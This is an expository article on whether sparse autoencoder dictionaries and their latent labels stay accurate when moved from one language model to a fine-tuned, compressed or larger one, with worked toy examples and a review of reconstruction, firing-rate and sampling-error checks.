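# Checking whether sparse autoencoder latents keep their meaning in another language model

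## What is a sparse dictionary, and how is it moved to another model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to describe the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites a long vector of numbers from inside the model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, so it is also called a dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. Published dictionaries usually come with a short label for each latent, such as "Python programming", based on the text that activates it. Training and labelling a dictionary is expensive, so researchers often take one made for one model (the source model) and apply it, labels included, to a fine-tuned version, a compressed version, or a larger model of the same family (the target model). Researchers have to test whether the labels are still accurate in the target model, and the result can differ between latents.

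### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from them and adds the result to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, and most work on SAEs in larger models has used it. The value of the residual stream at one token and layer is an activation vector.

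The individual numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model represents more features than it has directions, so it stores them in overlapping directions and one number responds to several unrelated things. An SAE spreads the vector over many more latents than the vector has numbers and lets only a few be active at once. The *Qwen-Scope* (2026) dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, have about 65,000 latents per layer, of which 50 or 100 are active on any one token.

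### The equations

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the activation vector, f(x) is the list of latent activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training moves x̂ closer to x while limiting how many entries of f(x) are nonzero.

Each latent's encoder direction is one row of W_enc. The dot product of that row with the activation vector x is large when the two point the same way. The latent's bias, one entry of b_enc, shifts the result, so a latent with a strongly negative bias fires only on a close match. The latent's decoder direction is one column of W_dec, which is added to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's activation. The other bias, b_dec, is a constant added to every reconstruction. In Gemma Scope, a latent's encoder and decoder directions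 start out aligned but can diverge during training.

The function σ is the firing rule, which has three common versions. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. TopK keeps the K largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps values above a positive threshold, learned separately for each latent, and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a toy dictionary has three latents, two-dimensional activations and a b_dec of zero. One token's activation is (3, 4) in the source model, and fine-tuning moves it to (4, 2).

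| Latent | Encoder direction | Bias | Decoder direction | Value before σ at (3, 4) | Value before σ at (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | −1 | (1, 0) | −2 | 1 |
| B | (−1, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | −3 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 4 |

With ReLU, only C fires on this token in the source model. Its activation is 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs (3, 4) exactly. In the fine-tuned model, C fires at 4 and A also fires, at 1, although the dictionary's weights have not changed. The reconstruction is (1, 0) + (2.4, 3.2) = (3.4, 3.2), which is moderately far from the true (4, 2).

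Depending on the firing rule, the same shift in the model can change which latents fire in one dictionary but not in another. Under TopK with K = 1, C is the only latent that fires on either activation. Latent A also does not fire under JumpReLU if its threshold is 2.

### Frozen, mapped and refitted dictionaries

Frozen transfer applies the source model's dictionary to the target model without changing any of the dictionary's weights. It works only when both models have activation vectors of the same length, which is true of most fine-tuned and compressed versions. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies official Gemma Scope dictionaries to models after pruning has removed up to half of their weights. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and uses the original model's published SAEs, unchanged, to find the latents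 that fine-tuning disrupted. The advantage of freezing the SAE is that any change in a latent's output on the same text must come from the model.

Mapped transfer is for models whose activation spaces differ. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained two affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) between pairs of models, such as the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. One map converts the large model's activations into the small model's space, where the original SAE processes them, and the other converts the output back. Together, these steps form an SAE for the large model, whose weights can be calculated directly from the old ones and the two maps. The list of latents stays the same, as does each latent's response to a vector in the source space. But the maps introduce their own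 errors, so a latent that behaves oddly in the target may do so because of the map rather than the model.

In a recent variant, *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates states from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 into one shared space and trains a single SAE on them. It then connects a fifth model, OLMo, using only an adapter, without training the SAE further.

A refitted dictionary begins with the source weights and trains further on the target model's activations. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by starting from the SAE for the matching pretrained model and continuing training on responses that the chat model had written. They wanted SAEs that were directly comparable with the originals, and they report faster convergence. Chen and colleagues combined mapping with refitting on two small Pythia models, and reached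 about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch. Refitting preserves the numbering of the latents, but every latent's encoder and decoder directions can change, and some of that change would happen even if the two models were identical. A label written for a latent before refitting therefore describes weights that have since changed.

### Three senses of a latent's meaning

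People use "meaning" for at least three things when they describe a latent. One is the set of texts on which the latent fires, which anyone with the model, the dictionary and a corpus can measure.

A latent also has an explanation attached to it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure for producing one. Researchers run the model over a large dataset, sample passages on which the latent fires, prioritizing those where it fires most strongly, and give them to a second language model, which writes a short description. The explanation is therefore a claim about the texts on which the latent fires. Its wording stays the same when the dictionary is moved to another model, but its accuracy can change.

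The remaining sense is the latent's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires mainly on text about business competition and, when active, pushes the output towards the concept of war. An explanation based on only the firing texts or only the output would miss one of these concepts. Together, the two concepts fit phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

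Often, the effect of amplifying a latent has even less to do with the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. They gave each latent an input score, for how closely the tokens that activate it match the tokens associated with its decoder direction, and an output score, for how far amplifying it promotes those tokens in the output. Latents rarely scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", but moderate amplification did not make the model write about anything primary, and strong amplification made it repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero, yet amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. Liu and Deng explain this using the equations, in which the encoder direction determines when a latent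 fires and the decoder direction separately determines what it adds.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observations of when latents fire, and of what the model outputs at the time, do not in general determine the effect of intervening on a latent. In one of their cases, Gemma 2 9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and a statistical method ranked the latents most associated with the answer. Removing the top latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

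The usual checks on individual latents mainly test the texts that make a latent fire and the explanation given for it. A latent can pass all of these checks and still do something different in the target model, because fine-tuning may also have changed the later layers that act on its decoder direction.

### Why people reuse dictionaries

The main reason to reuse an SAE on another model is that training a new one can take a great deal of computation and storage. The Gemma Scope SAEs took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. For the successor, Google DeepMind (2025) stored roughly 110 petabytes and trained over a trillion parameters. Few groups can do this once, let alone again for each fine-tuned model. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studies language models that write by filling in masked tokens, gives this as its motive for testing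 whether a base model's SAE works on the instruction-tuned version. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained new SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, but for the largest of the three they released SAEs for only some of the residual-stream layers.

More dictionaries are also available for base models, the versions that exist before instruction tuning, than for instruction-tuned ones. *Qwen-Scope* offers 14 groups of SAEs for seven models, only one of which is instruction-tuned. Someone who wants to study the chat version of one of the other six must either move a dictionary to it or train a new one.

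A dictionary can have millions of latents, too many for people to interpret by hand, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an automated pipeline for writing and scoring explanations, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, put the cost of explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at 1,300 dollars with an open model and 8,500 dollars with a stronger commercial one, compared with about 200,000 dollars with earlier methods. At the lower rate, explaining the 30 million latents of Gemma Scope would cost roughly 26,000 dollars. Relabelling is therefore no longer prohibitively expensive. The old labels are attractive partly because they are convenient to use, since Neuronpedia (2026), a public library, already holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data, indexed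 by latent. *SharedSAE* (2026) notes that researchers still train and describe a separate SAE for each model, and proposes a single shared dictionary to end the duplication.

### What a false label costs

A label can become false without any sign of it in the computation. A frozen encoder returns a value for every latent on any vector of the right length, and the library returns the same label for latent 4,071 whichever model the vector came from. Good reconstruction is only weak evidence that the labels still hold, since *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) reports that base-model SAEs reconstruct chat-model activations well even on tokens where largely different latents fire.

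Researchers studying fine-tuning might find that some latents changed, look up their explanations, and conclude that fine-tuning disrupted the model's handling of legal language. If those latents now fire on something else, the researchers have detected a real change but described it incorrectly. Similarly, a safety team that monitors a chat model through a latent labelled "requests for weapons" may get alarms on harmless text and none on actual requests for weapons.

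Some labels are already poor in the source model. Liu and Deng say that automated explanations are often only broad summaries of the text around a latent's firing. A label that fits badly in the target model therefore doesn't prove that the latent's meaning changed, unless the label fitted well in the source.

Four checks can reveal such failures by comparing a latent's behaviour in the two models. A firing-rate check compares the fraction of tokens on which the latent's activation is above zero. A count of dead and dense latents finds dead ones, which have stopped firing on the sample of text, and dense ones, which have begun to fire on a large share of tokens, commonly more than 10%. An overlap check compares the latent's top-activating examples, the passages on which it fires most strongly. An explanation check tests whether a language model given only the old label can still identify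 the passages on which the latent fires, or whether a new explanation, written from the target model's passages, agrees with the old one.

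## Can a transferred dictionary rebuild activations well although its latents have changed meaning?

Yes. A frozen dictionary with two latents is enough to show it.

### A swap that leaves the reconstruction perfect

Suppose a source model and a target model both have two-dimensional activations and share a ReLU dictionary with two latents. Latent 1's encoder and decoder directions are both (1, 0), latent 2's are both (0, 1), and all biases are zero. In the source model, contracts produce the activation (2, 0) and recipes produce (0, 2), so latent 1 is labeled "contracts" and latent 2 is labeled "recipes". In the target model, contracts produce (0, 2) and recipes produce (2, 0).

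| Model | Text | Activation | Latent 1 ("contracts") | Latent 2 ("recipes") | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Contract | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Source | Recipe | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | (0, 2) |
| Target | Contract | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | (0, 2) |
| Target | Recipe | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) |

The dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly in both models, yet both labels are false in the target. The standard summary of reconstruction quality is unexplained variance:

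$$U = \frac{E\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{E\,\|x-E[x]\|^2}$$

Here E is an average over tokens. The formula uses only activations and reconstructions, so exchanging the texts that produced them cannot change its value. Researchers often also replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much its prediction loss rises. In this example the loss does not rise, because the reconstruction equals the activation. The number of active latents per token stays at one, and if contracts and recipes are equally common, each latent's firing rate stays at 50%.

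Comparing the two models' activations on the same text reveals the swap. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and here it is 0 between source and target for both kinds of text. Light fine-tuning is unlikely to move activations that far, but smaller movements can also make a label false. If the activations for contracts moved only to (1.6, 1.2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the original activations, the reconstruction would still be perfect and the "recipes" latent would fire on every contract.

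### Changing the basis of a refitted dictionary

Refitting allows more freedom, because the dictionary's own directions can move. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give the argument for a linear autoencoder, a simplified SAE with no firing rule and no biases. Its decoder W has columns of length one at right angles to each other, and its encoder is the transpose of W. The latents are z = Wᵀx and the reconstruction is WWᵀx. Now let Q be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, and replace W with W' = WQ:

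$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$$

The reconstruction of every activation stays the same, but the latents become z' = Qᵀz. With a rotation of 45 degrees, the latent values in the example change from (2, 0) to (1.41, −1.41) for a contract and from (0, 2) to (1.41, 1.41) for a recipe. Latent 1, still labelled "contracts", now has the same value on both kinds of text. A classifier that uses all the latents can still give the same outputs, since Q can rotate its weights too, but a label describes a single latent and can become wrong.

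Real SAEs don't allow negative activations and limit how many latents fire, and both rules make reconstruction worse after this rotation. ReLU sets the −1.41 to zero, so the contract's reconstruction becomes (1, 1) instead of (2, 0). The recipe's reconstruction is still exact, but it takes two latents instead of one. If the two kinds of text are equally common, unexplained variance rises from zero to 50%. Under TopK with K = 1, it rises to 100%, which is no better than predicting the average activation.

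If every non-negative combination of latent values can occur, a linear change of basis keeps all values non-negative in both directions only if it renumbers the latents, rescales them by positive factors, or does both. Renumbering alone is enough to make labels false, as the swap shows. Wholesale renumbering is unlikely in a refitted dictionary because it starts from the old weights, but good reconstruction is not evidence against it.

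In practice only some combinations occur, which leaves more room for latents to change meaning while reconstruction stays good. The toy dictionary in the previous section had decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is 5 times the third direction, but it is also 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. Both codes (lists of latent activations) are exact and non-negative, and they have no active latent in common. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) restates the classical result that codes with at most K active latents are unique if the dictionary's spark is greater than 2K. The spark is the smallest number of the dictionary's directions that are linearly dependent. The toy dictionary has a spark of 3, so codes are unique for K = 1 but not for K = 2.

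### How much uniqueness sparsity provides

A stronger theorem covers the case in which the dictionary itself can change. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies it to TopK SAEs. If two dictionaries each give distinct outputs for distinct K-sparse codes, and both reconstruct a sufficiently varied dataset exactly, then they are the same up to the numbering and scale of their latents. But the dataset in the theorem contains K times the square of the number of ways to choose K latents, which is more than 10³⁵⁴ examples for a dictionary of 65,536 latents with 50 active.

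The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, though perhaps far more than necessary. For a synthetic test with 16 true features, 3 of them active at a time, it gives 940,800. Song and colleagues used 50,000, and their TopK SAE still learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE.

The theorem also assumes exact reconstruction, which SAEs on real models never achieve. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, the codes are not unique even when the decoder is fixed. For any continuous sparse encoder that reconstructs such a dictionary's inputs to a given accuracy, there is another that is equally accurate but activates different latents on some inputs. They also prove that codes are nearly unique when the directions of any latents that fire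 on typical inputs are close enough to perpendicular, and they report that the dictionaries they trained approximately meet this condition.

Training SAEs for sparsity seems to recover the true features well in easy conditions but badly in realistic ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four kinds of SAE on 100-dimensional artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features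 and the others 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with baselines whose directions or firing patterns they held at or near random values, using real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They report explained variance of 0.79 for these baselines and 0.85 for fully trained SAEs. The mildest baseline was only partly random, since each decoder direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random start. Still, the difference is only six percentage points, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has the right directions, let alone that a transferred one has kept them.

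### Transfer between base and chat models

Most early evidence for reusing dictionaries was evidence about reconstruction. In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers trained SAEs on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of three models, then applied each SAE, frozen, to the other version. The results for the chat versions, on ordinary web and book text, were:

| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | Active latents per token | Unexplained variance | Rise in loss |
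|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat version | 101 | 30.8% | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | Base version | 126 | 39.1% | 0.10 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat version | 27 | 23.9% | 0.43 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base version | 18 | 40.8% | 0.24 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat version | 60 | 20.9% | 0.06 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base version | 219 | 1,599% | 6.99 |

For Mistral, the base dictionary was nearly as good as the chat model's own. For Qwen, the base dictionary missed more of the variance than the chat model's own but did less damage to the model's predictions. For Gemma, the transfer failed completely, with errors about 16 times as large as the variation in the activations. The researchers attributed this to an unusually large difference between the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions.

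These figures exclude extremely long activation vectors, which make up under 1% of the total and often occur at the token that marks the start of a text. With those included, the variance left unexplained by the base dictionary rose to 68% on Mistral's chat version and 260% on Qwen's. Refitting solved this with little data. After further training on 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for the original, the Mistral dictionary left 35% of the variance unexplained, compared with 31% for the chat model's own dictionary. The Qwen dictionary reached 26% after 2.5 million tokens, compared with 24% for the chat model's own. The group did not try refitting on Gemma, where the need was greatest. It also did not compare individual latents, which it named as the next step.

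*DLM-Scope* repeated this kind of test on the mask-filling model Dream-7B. It trained one set of SAEs on the base version and another on the instruction-tuned version, at six layers, and inserted each set into the instruction-tuned model. At five of the layers, the two sets had almost the same effect on the model's loss. At layer 27, the deepest of the six, the base SAE raised the loss more, and the difference was much larger on answers the model had written itself.

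The experiment supports the claim that base SAEs still reconstruct well at most depths, which is weaker than the abstract's conclusion that SAE features are stable during post-training. The two sets of SAEs came from separate training runs, and they could have the same effect on loss without sharing any latents. Explained variance and effect on loss were themselves only loosely related. When both sets were inserted into the base model, their explained variance at layer 1 differed noticeably, but their effect on loss was very similar.

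### Similar activations, different codes

In the swap example, the activations moved a long way and the sparsity of the codes stayed the same. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports almost the reverse, with activations that barely moved and codes that changed a great deal. The study fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each and the fourth had 50. At layers 7, 13 and 22, the study compared the original and fine-tuned models token by token on held-out examples, with 13 for tool calling and 100 for each of the other tasks. It measured the cosine similarity between the models' raw activations and between their codes from frozen SAEs.

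The cosine similarity between raw activations was at least 0.96 throughout. The similarity between codes was much lower for the widest dictionary, which has 262,144 latents. After MultiNLI training, it was 0.874 at layer 7, 0.830 at layer 13 and 0.557 at layer 22. (The last figure is from the paper's results table; its introduction gives 0.509.) The paper interprets the gap between the two measures as semantic drift that isn't visible in the raw activations.

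But the firing rule would produce a gap even if the activations had shifted in a random direction. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 2 and a value of 2.1 before thresholding. If a small shift lowers that value to 1.9, the latent's activation falls from 2.1 to zero. When only a few latents in ten thousand fire on a token, most of those few are just above their thresholds, so such cases are common in a wide dictionary.

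A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Assume that latents' values before thresholding are normally distributed with the same threshold for all, that values in the two models have a correlation equal to the raw cosine of 0.96, and that 100 of the 262,144 latents fire on each token. If u and v are a latent's values in the original and fine-tuned models, and τ is the threshold, about 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, the expected cosine between codes is

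$$\frac{E[\,uv\,;\ u>\tau,\ v>\tau\,]}{E[\,u^2\,;\ u>\tau\,]} \approx 0.63$$

With 50 active latents instead of 100, the answer is 0.61. So a shift that favoured no latent over any other would already take the cosine from 1 to about 0.63, which is roughly five-sixths of the fall to 0.557. The same calculation for layer 7, where the raw cosine was 0.996, gives 0.89, close to the measured 0.874. For all four tasks at layer 22:

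| Task | Raw cosine | Cosine between codes, measured | Cosine between codes, thresholding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.960 | 0.557 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K | 0.968 | 0.708 | 0.67 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.980 | 0.707 | 0.74 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 | 0.71 |

The estimate is crude because real activations have a large component in common, which can raise the raw cosine and hide larger movements in the rest of the vector, and because real latents have different thresholds. The size of a shift also doesn't determine its effect. Tool calling's activations moved slightly further than WildJailbreak's, but its codes changed far less, perhaps because the shift ran along directions that pushed few latents across their thresholds. A better test, which the paper doesn't report, would add random vectors of the same length as the fine-tuning shift to the original activations and measure how much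 the codes change.

This sensitivity also occurs outside language models. Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, found that sparse codes of handwritten digits can change a lot when the image changes only slightly. They attribute this to some combinations of active dictionary directions nearly canceling out, rather than to thresholding. The coefficients in such a combination can change considerably while the weighted sum of the directions hardly changes.

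The same doubt affects the paper's account of which latents changed. The paper added the main directions of change to the original model's activations, found the latents that most often switched on or off, looked up their published explanations, and had a language model sort these into seven categories. After MultiNLI training, four of the ten latents listed for layer 22 (40%) were about code, although the task contains no code. The paper counts this as evidence that fine-tuning disrupts unrelated features, but ten latents is a small sample. Latents about code might also be unusually close to their thresholds, in which case a random shift would disrupt them too.

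None of this proves that the latents kept their meaning. Galichin and colleagues also found that different latents fired in base and chat models despite good reconstruction. But the cosine similarity between whole codes combines all the latents into one score. It can fall because thousands of latents each switch on or off occasionally on borderline tokens, which would leave their labels mostly accurate, or because a smaller number now respond to something else.

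### Reconstruction restored, single latents less useful

Gupte and colleagues included a control for the effects of continued training, which the fine-tuning study lacked. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each on about 5 million tokens written by the previous generation. The control models started from the same weights and had the same amount of training, but on fresh human-written text. The researchers report the difference between the self-trained and control models at each generation, which removes the change that any continued training would cause. By the fifth generation, the self-trained models were clearly worse at predicting real text. Their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

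When applied frozen, the original SAEs reconstructed activations steadily worse on the self-trained line. In Pythia, this happened with three dictionary sizes and three kinds of SAE, and the largest dictionary was affected most. In Gemma, the damage was small at layer 5, moderate at layer 12, and large and growing at layer 19. Refitting each SAE to each generation removed most of the extra reconstruction error in both models. The activations were therefore still easy to describe sparsely, but the old dictionaries no longer matched them.

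To test whether single latents were still useful, Gupte and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on 35 tasks such as recognising a text's language, its topic or a person's profession. Some probes could use every latent, and others only the best one, two or five. In Pythia, the probes with access to all latents did about as well as in the control. Those limited to a few latents got worse with each generation, most of all those with a single latent, and refitting did not repair this. The information was still in the codes but spread over more latents. The change-of-basis argument shows that this can happen without harming reconstruction, but the researchers do not claim that refitting rotated the dictionary.

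In Gemma the results were mixed. Probes on a few latents got worse mainly at layer 12, where refitting repaired much of the damage. Their performance hardly changed at layer 5, and it rose and fell without a clear trend at layer 19, where frozen reconstruction had worsened most. Two other tests switched off the latents most closely associated with a concept and measured the effect on probes. The first is meant to remove a misleading association, such as that between gender and profession. It showed some damage in later generations, which refitting did not consistently repair. The second checks whether switching off one concept's latents leaves probes for other concepts unaffected, and it showed no consistent pattern.

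The Pythia result is therefore the main evidence here that refitting can restore reconstruction without restoring individual latents. It comes from one layer of a small model after an extreme form of training, with no human-written text mixed in. Each line of models was trained only once, so the reported error bars cover variation in refitting the SAEs but not in training the models.

The probes also don't directly test whether a latent's label is still true, because they use whichever latents best separate the classes in the model under test. If the latent that had recognised French stopped doing so and another took over, the score could stay the same. Probes on a few latents can detect information spreading across more latents, as in the rotation, but not two latents exchanging roles, as in the swap. Detecting an exchange requires comparing when the same numbered latent fires in the source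 and target models.

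## How far do firing rates shift, and which latents die or become dense?

How far firing rates shift depends heavily on the pair of models. In an early study, most latents fired about as often in a mathematics fine-tune of Mistral-7B as in the base model. In a Python fine-tune of Gemma v1 2B, almost half of the dictionary's latents fired even though they had not fired in the base model.

Comparing firing rates takes the least computation of any latent-by-latent check, because it needs only one count per latent in each model. But it misses exchanges like the one between "contracts" and "recipes", in which both latents kept a rate of 50%.

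### Counting firings

The check has five steps:

1. Cut a sample of text into tokens once, and run the same sequences through both models, with the same sequence length and the same start-of-text token.
2. Encode both models' activation vectors with the frozen dictionary.
3. Count each latent's firings in each model, and divide by the number of tokens to get its firing rates.
4. For latents that fired in both models, subtract the log10 of the source rate from the log10 of the target rate.
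5. List separately the latents that died (fired only in the source), revived (fired only in the target) or became dense.

Logarithms are useful because rates range from one token in hundreds of thousands to more than one in ten. A difference of 0.3 means the rate doubled, whether from 0.001% to 0.002% or from 5% to 10%.

The cutoffs are conventions. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which studies image models, uses a cutoff of 1% instead of 10% for dense latents, and counts latents as almost dead if their firing rate is below one in 10 million. The choice of cutoff can greatly change how many latents count as dense. In one Gemma 2 dictionary applied to a pruned model, 13.3% of latents fire on more than 1% of tokens, but only 0.2% fire on more than 10%.

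### Two fine-tuned models, two results

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (Kutsyk et al., 2024) compared two pairs of models on 256,000 tokens from each dictionary's training data. The first pair was Mistral-7B and MetaMath, a version fine-tuned on mathematics problems, with a dictionary of 65,536 latents at layer 8 of the residual stream. The second was Gemma v1 2B and a version fine-tuned on Python code, with 16,384 latents at layer 6. The Python model was trained from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, so it was two steps away from the base model. The firing counts include activation vectors with extremely large norms, which the researchers excluded only when measuring reconstruction.

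| Measure | Mistral-7B → MetaMath | Gemma v1 2B → Python fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | 0.76% → 0.64% | 48.1% → 0.1% |
| Active latents per token | 83.4 → 90.2 | 53.6 → 84.7 |
| Unexplained variance | 32% → 42% | 3% → 1,127% |
| Correlation of log10 firing rates | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Average cosine between raw activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |

In Mistral, a few latents died and more revived, so the number of dead latents fell by about 80 out of 65,536. In Gemma, about 7,900 latents revived and only two died. The firing rates of Gemma's other latents also moved closer together. Most were between 0.01% and 10% in the base model and between 0.1% and 10% in the fine-tuned model, with the distribution peaking near 0.3% after fine-tuning.

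The correlation between log firing rates would still be 1 if every latent fired three times as often in the target model, so it can miss a uniform shift. It also depends on how dead latents are handled. Their rate is zero, which has no logarithm, so Kutsyk and colleagues added a small constant to every rate first. On 256,000 tokens, a live latent has a log10 rate of at least −5.4. If the constant were 10⁻¹⁰, dead latents would have a value of −10, and in a dictionary that is half dead, this arbitrary gap could dominate the result. Reporting the correlation and median shift for latents alive in both models, and counting deaths and revivals separately, would be more informative.

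The revived latents fired only weakly. In a sample of 100 from Gemma, the highest activation on any token was 1.1, while the two models' activation vectors for the same token were typically about 120 apart. Kutsyk and colleagues concluded that these latents' directions were only slightly wrong for the new model and that a little more training of the dictionary would fix them.

However, for latents that are dead in one model, the researchers' measure depends mostly on how often the latent fires in the other model and hardly at all on how strongly. They averaged the difference in log10 activation over all tokens, replacing zero with 10⁻¹⁰. A token counts as 0 if the latent fires in neither model, 9 if it fires at strength 0.1, and 11 if it fires at strength 10. The average is therefore roughly ten times the firing rate.

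Gemma's revived latents averaged 0.025, which implies that they fired on about one token in 400. Across 7,900 latents, that makes about 20 of the 85 firings per token. So nearly a quarter of the latents active on a typical token of the Python model had not fired in the base model's sample, and any labels they had would be based on very little evidence.

In Mistral, the average was 0.0003, or about eight firings per latent in the whole sample. This low average is mainly a sign of rare firing, though the researchers took it as a sign of weak firing. The two Gemma latents that died scored 0.34 and 3.19, which implies that they fired on about 3% and 30% of tokens in the base model. At least one dense latent therefore stopped firing.

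### How much of this could be sampling error?

A latent that never fires in a sample may just be rare. If tokens were independent, the chance that a latent with firing rate f would not fire at all in N tokens would be

$$P(\text{no firings}) = (1-f)^N \approx e^{-Nf}$$

A latent that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens has a chance of e^(−2.56), or about 8%, of never firing in 256,000 tokens. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of no firings in N tokens is about 3/N, so a latent that is "dead" on this sample could still fire about 12 times per million tokens. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10 million, the "almost dead" cutoff used for image models, would take about 30 million tokens.

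Tokens from the same document aren't independent, which makes the problem worse. A latent for chess may fire many times in one article and then not at all in thousands of others. If its firings come in bursts of ten, the sample contains only a tenth as many independent events:

| True firing rate | Expected firings in 256,000 tokens | Chance of none, independent tokens | Chance of none, bursts of ten |
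|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 77% | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.6 | 8% | 77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26 | under 0.01% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 256 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If a latent fires in such bursts, observing zero firings would only show that its rate is below about 1.2 in 10,000. Researchers can estimate the real uncertainty by resampling whole documents instead of single tokens.

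Running both models on the same text removes much of this error. If each model were run on a different sample, a latent with an unchanged rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a 14% chance of firing in one sample but not the other, even if tokens were independent. On the same text, an unchanged model gives exactly the same counts.

The benefit also applies to common latents. Suppose a latent fires on 400 tokens in the source and 440 in the target. With separate samples, the difference of 40 has a standard error of √(400 + 440), or about 29, so it could easily be chance. With shared text, only the tokens on which the latent fires in one model but not the other contribute to the error. If there are 10 such tokens for the source and 50 for the target, the standard error is √60, or about 8, and the rise is unlikely to be chance. (Bursts would increase both errors.)

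*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) avoids small counts by testing only latents that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens in the source model. On the 500,000 tokens used for Gemma 2 2B, each of these latents fires more than 500 times. But only 7,144 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents qualify, so the test leaves out 56% of the dictionary, including all the rarest latents, which may have the most specific labels.

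### Why a rate can change although the meaning has not

If w is a latent's encoder direction, b its bias and μ the average activation, the latent's value on an activation x, before the firing rule, splits into two parts:

$$w\cdot x + b = (w\cdot\mu + b) + w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first part is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the text. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) uses this split to explain why so many latents are dead before an SAE's training begins. When the average activation is large compared with the variation around it, latents that point away from the average never fire, and those that point along it fire on every input. For the protein model AlphaFold3, subtracting the average cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

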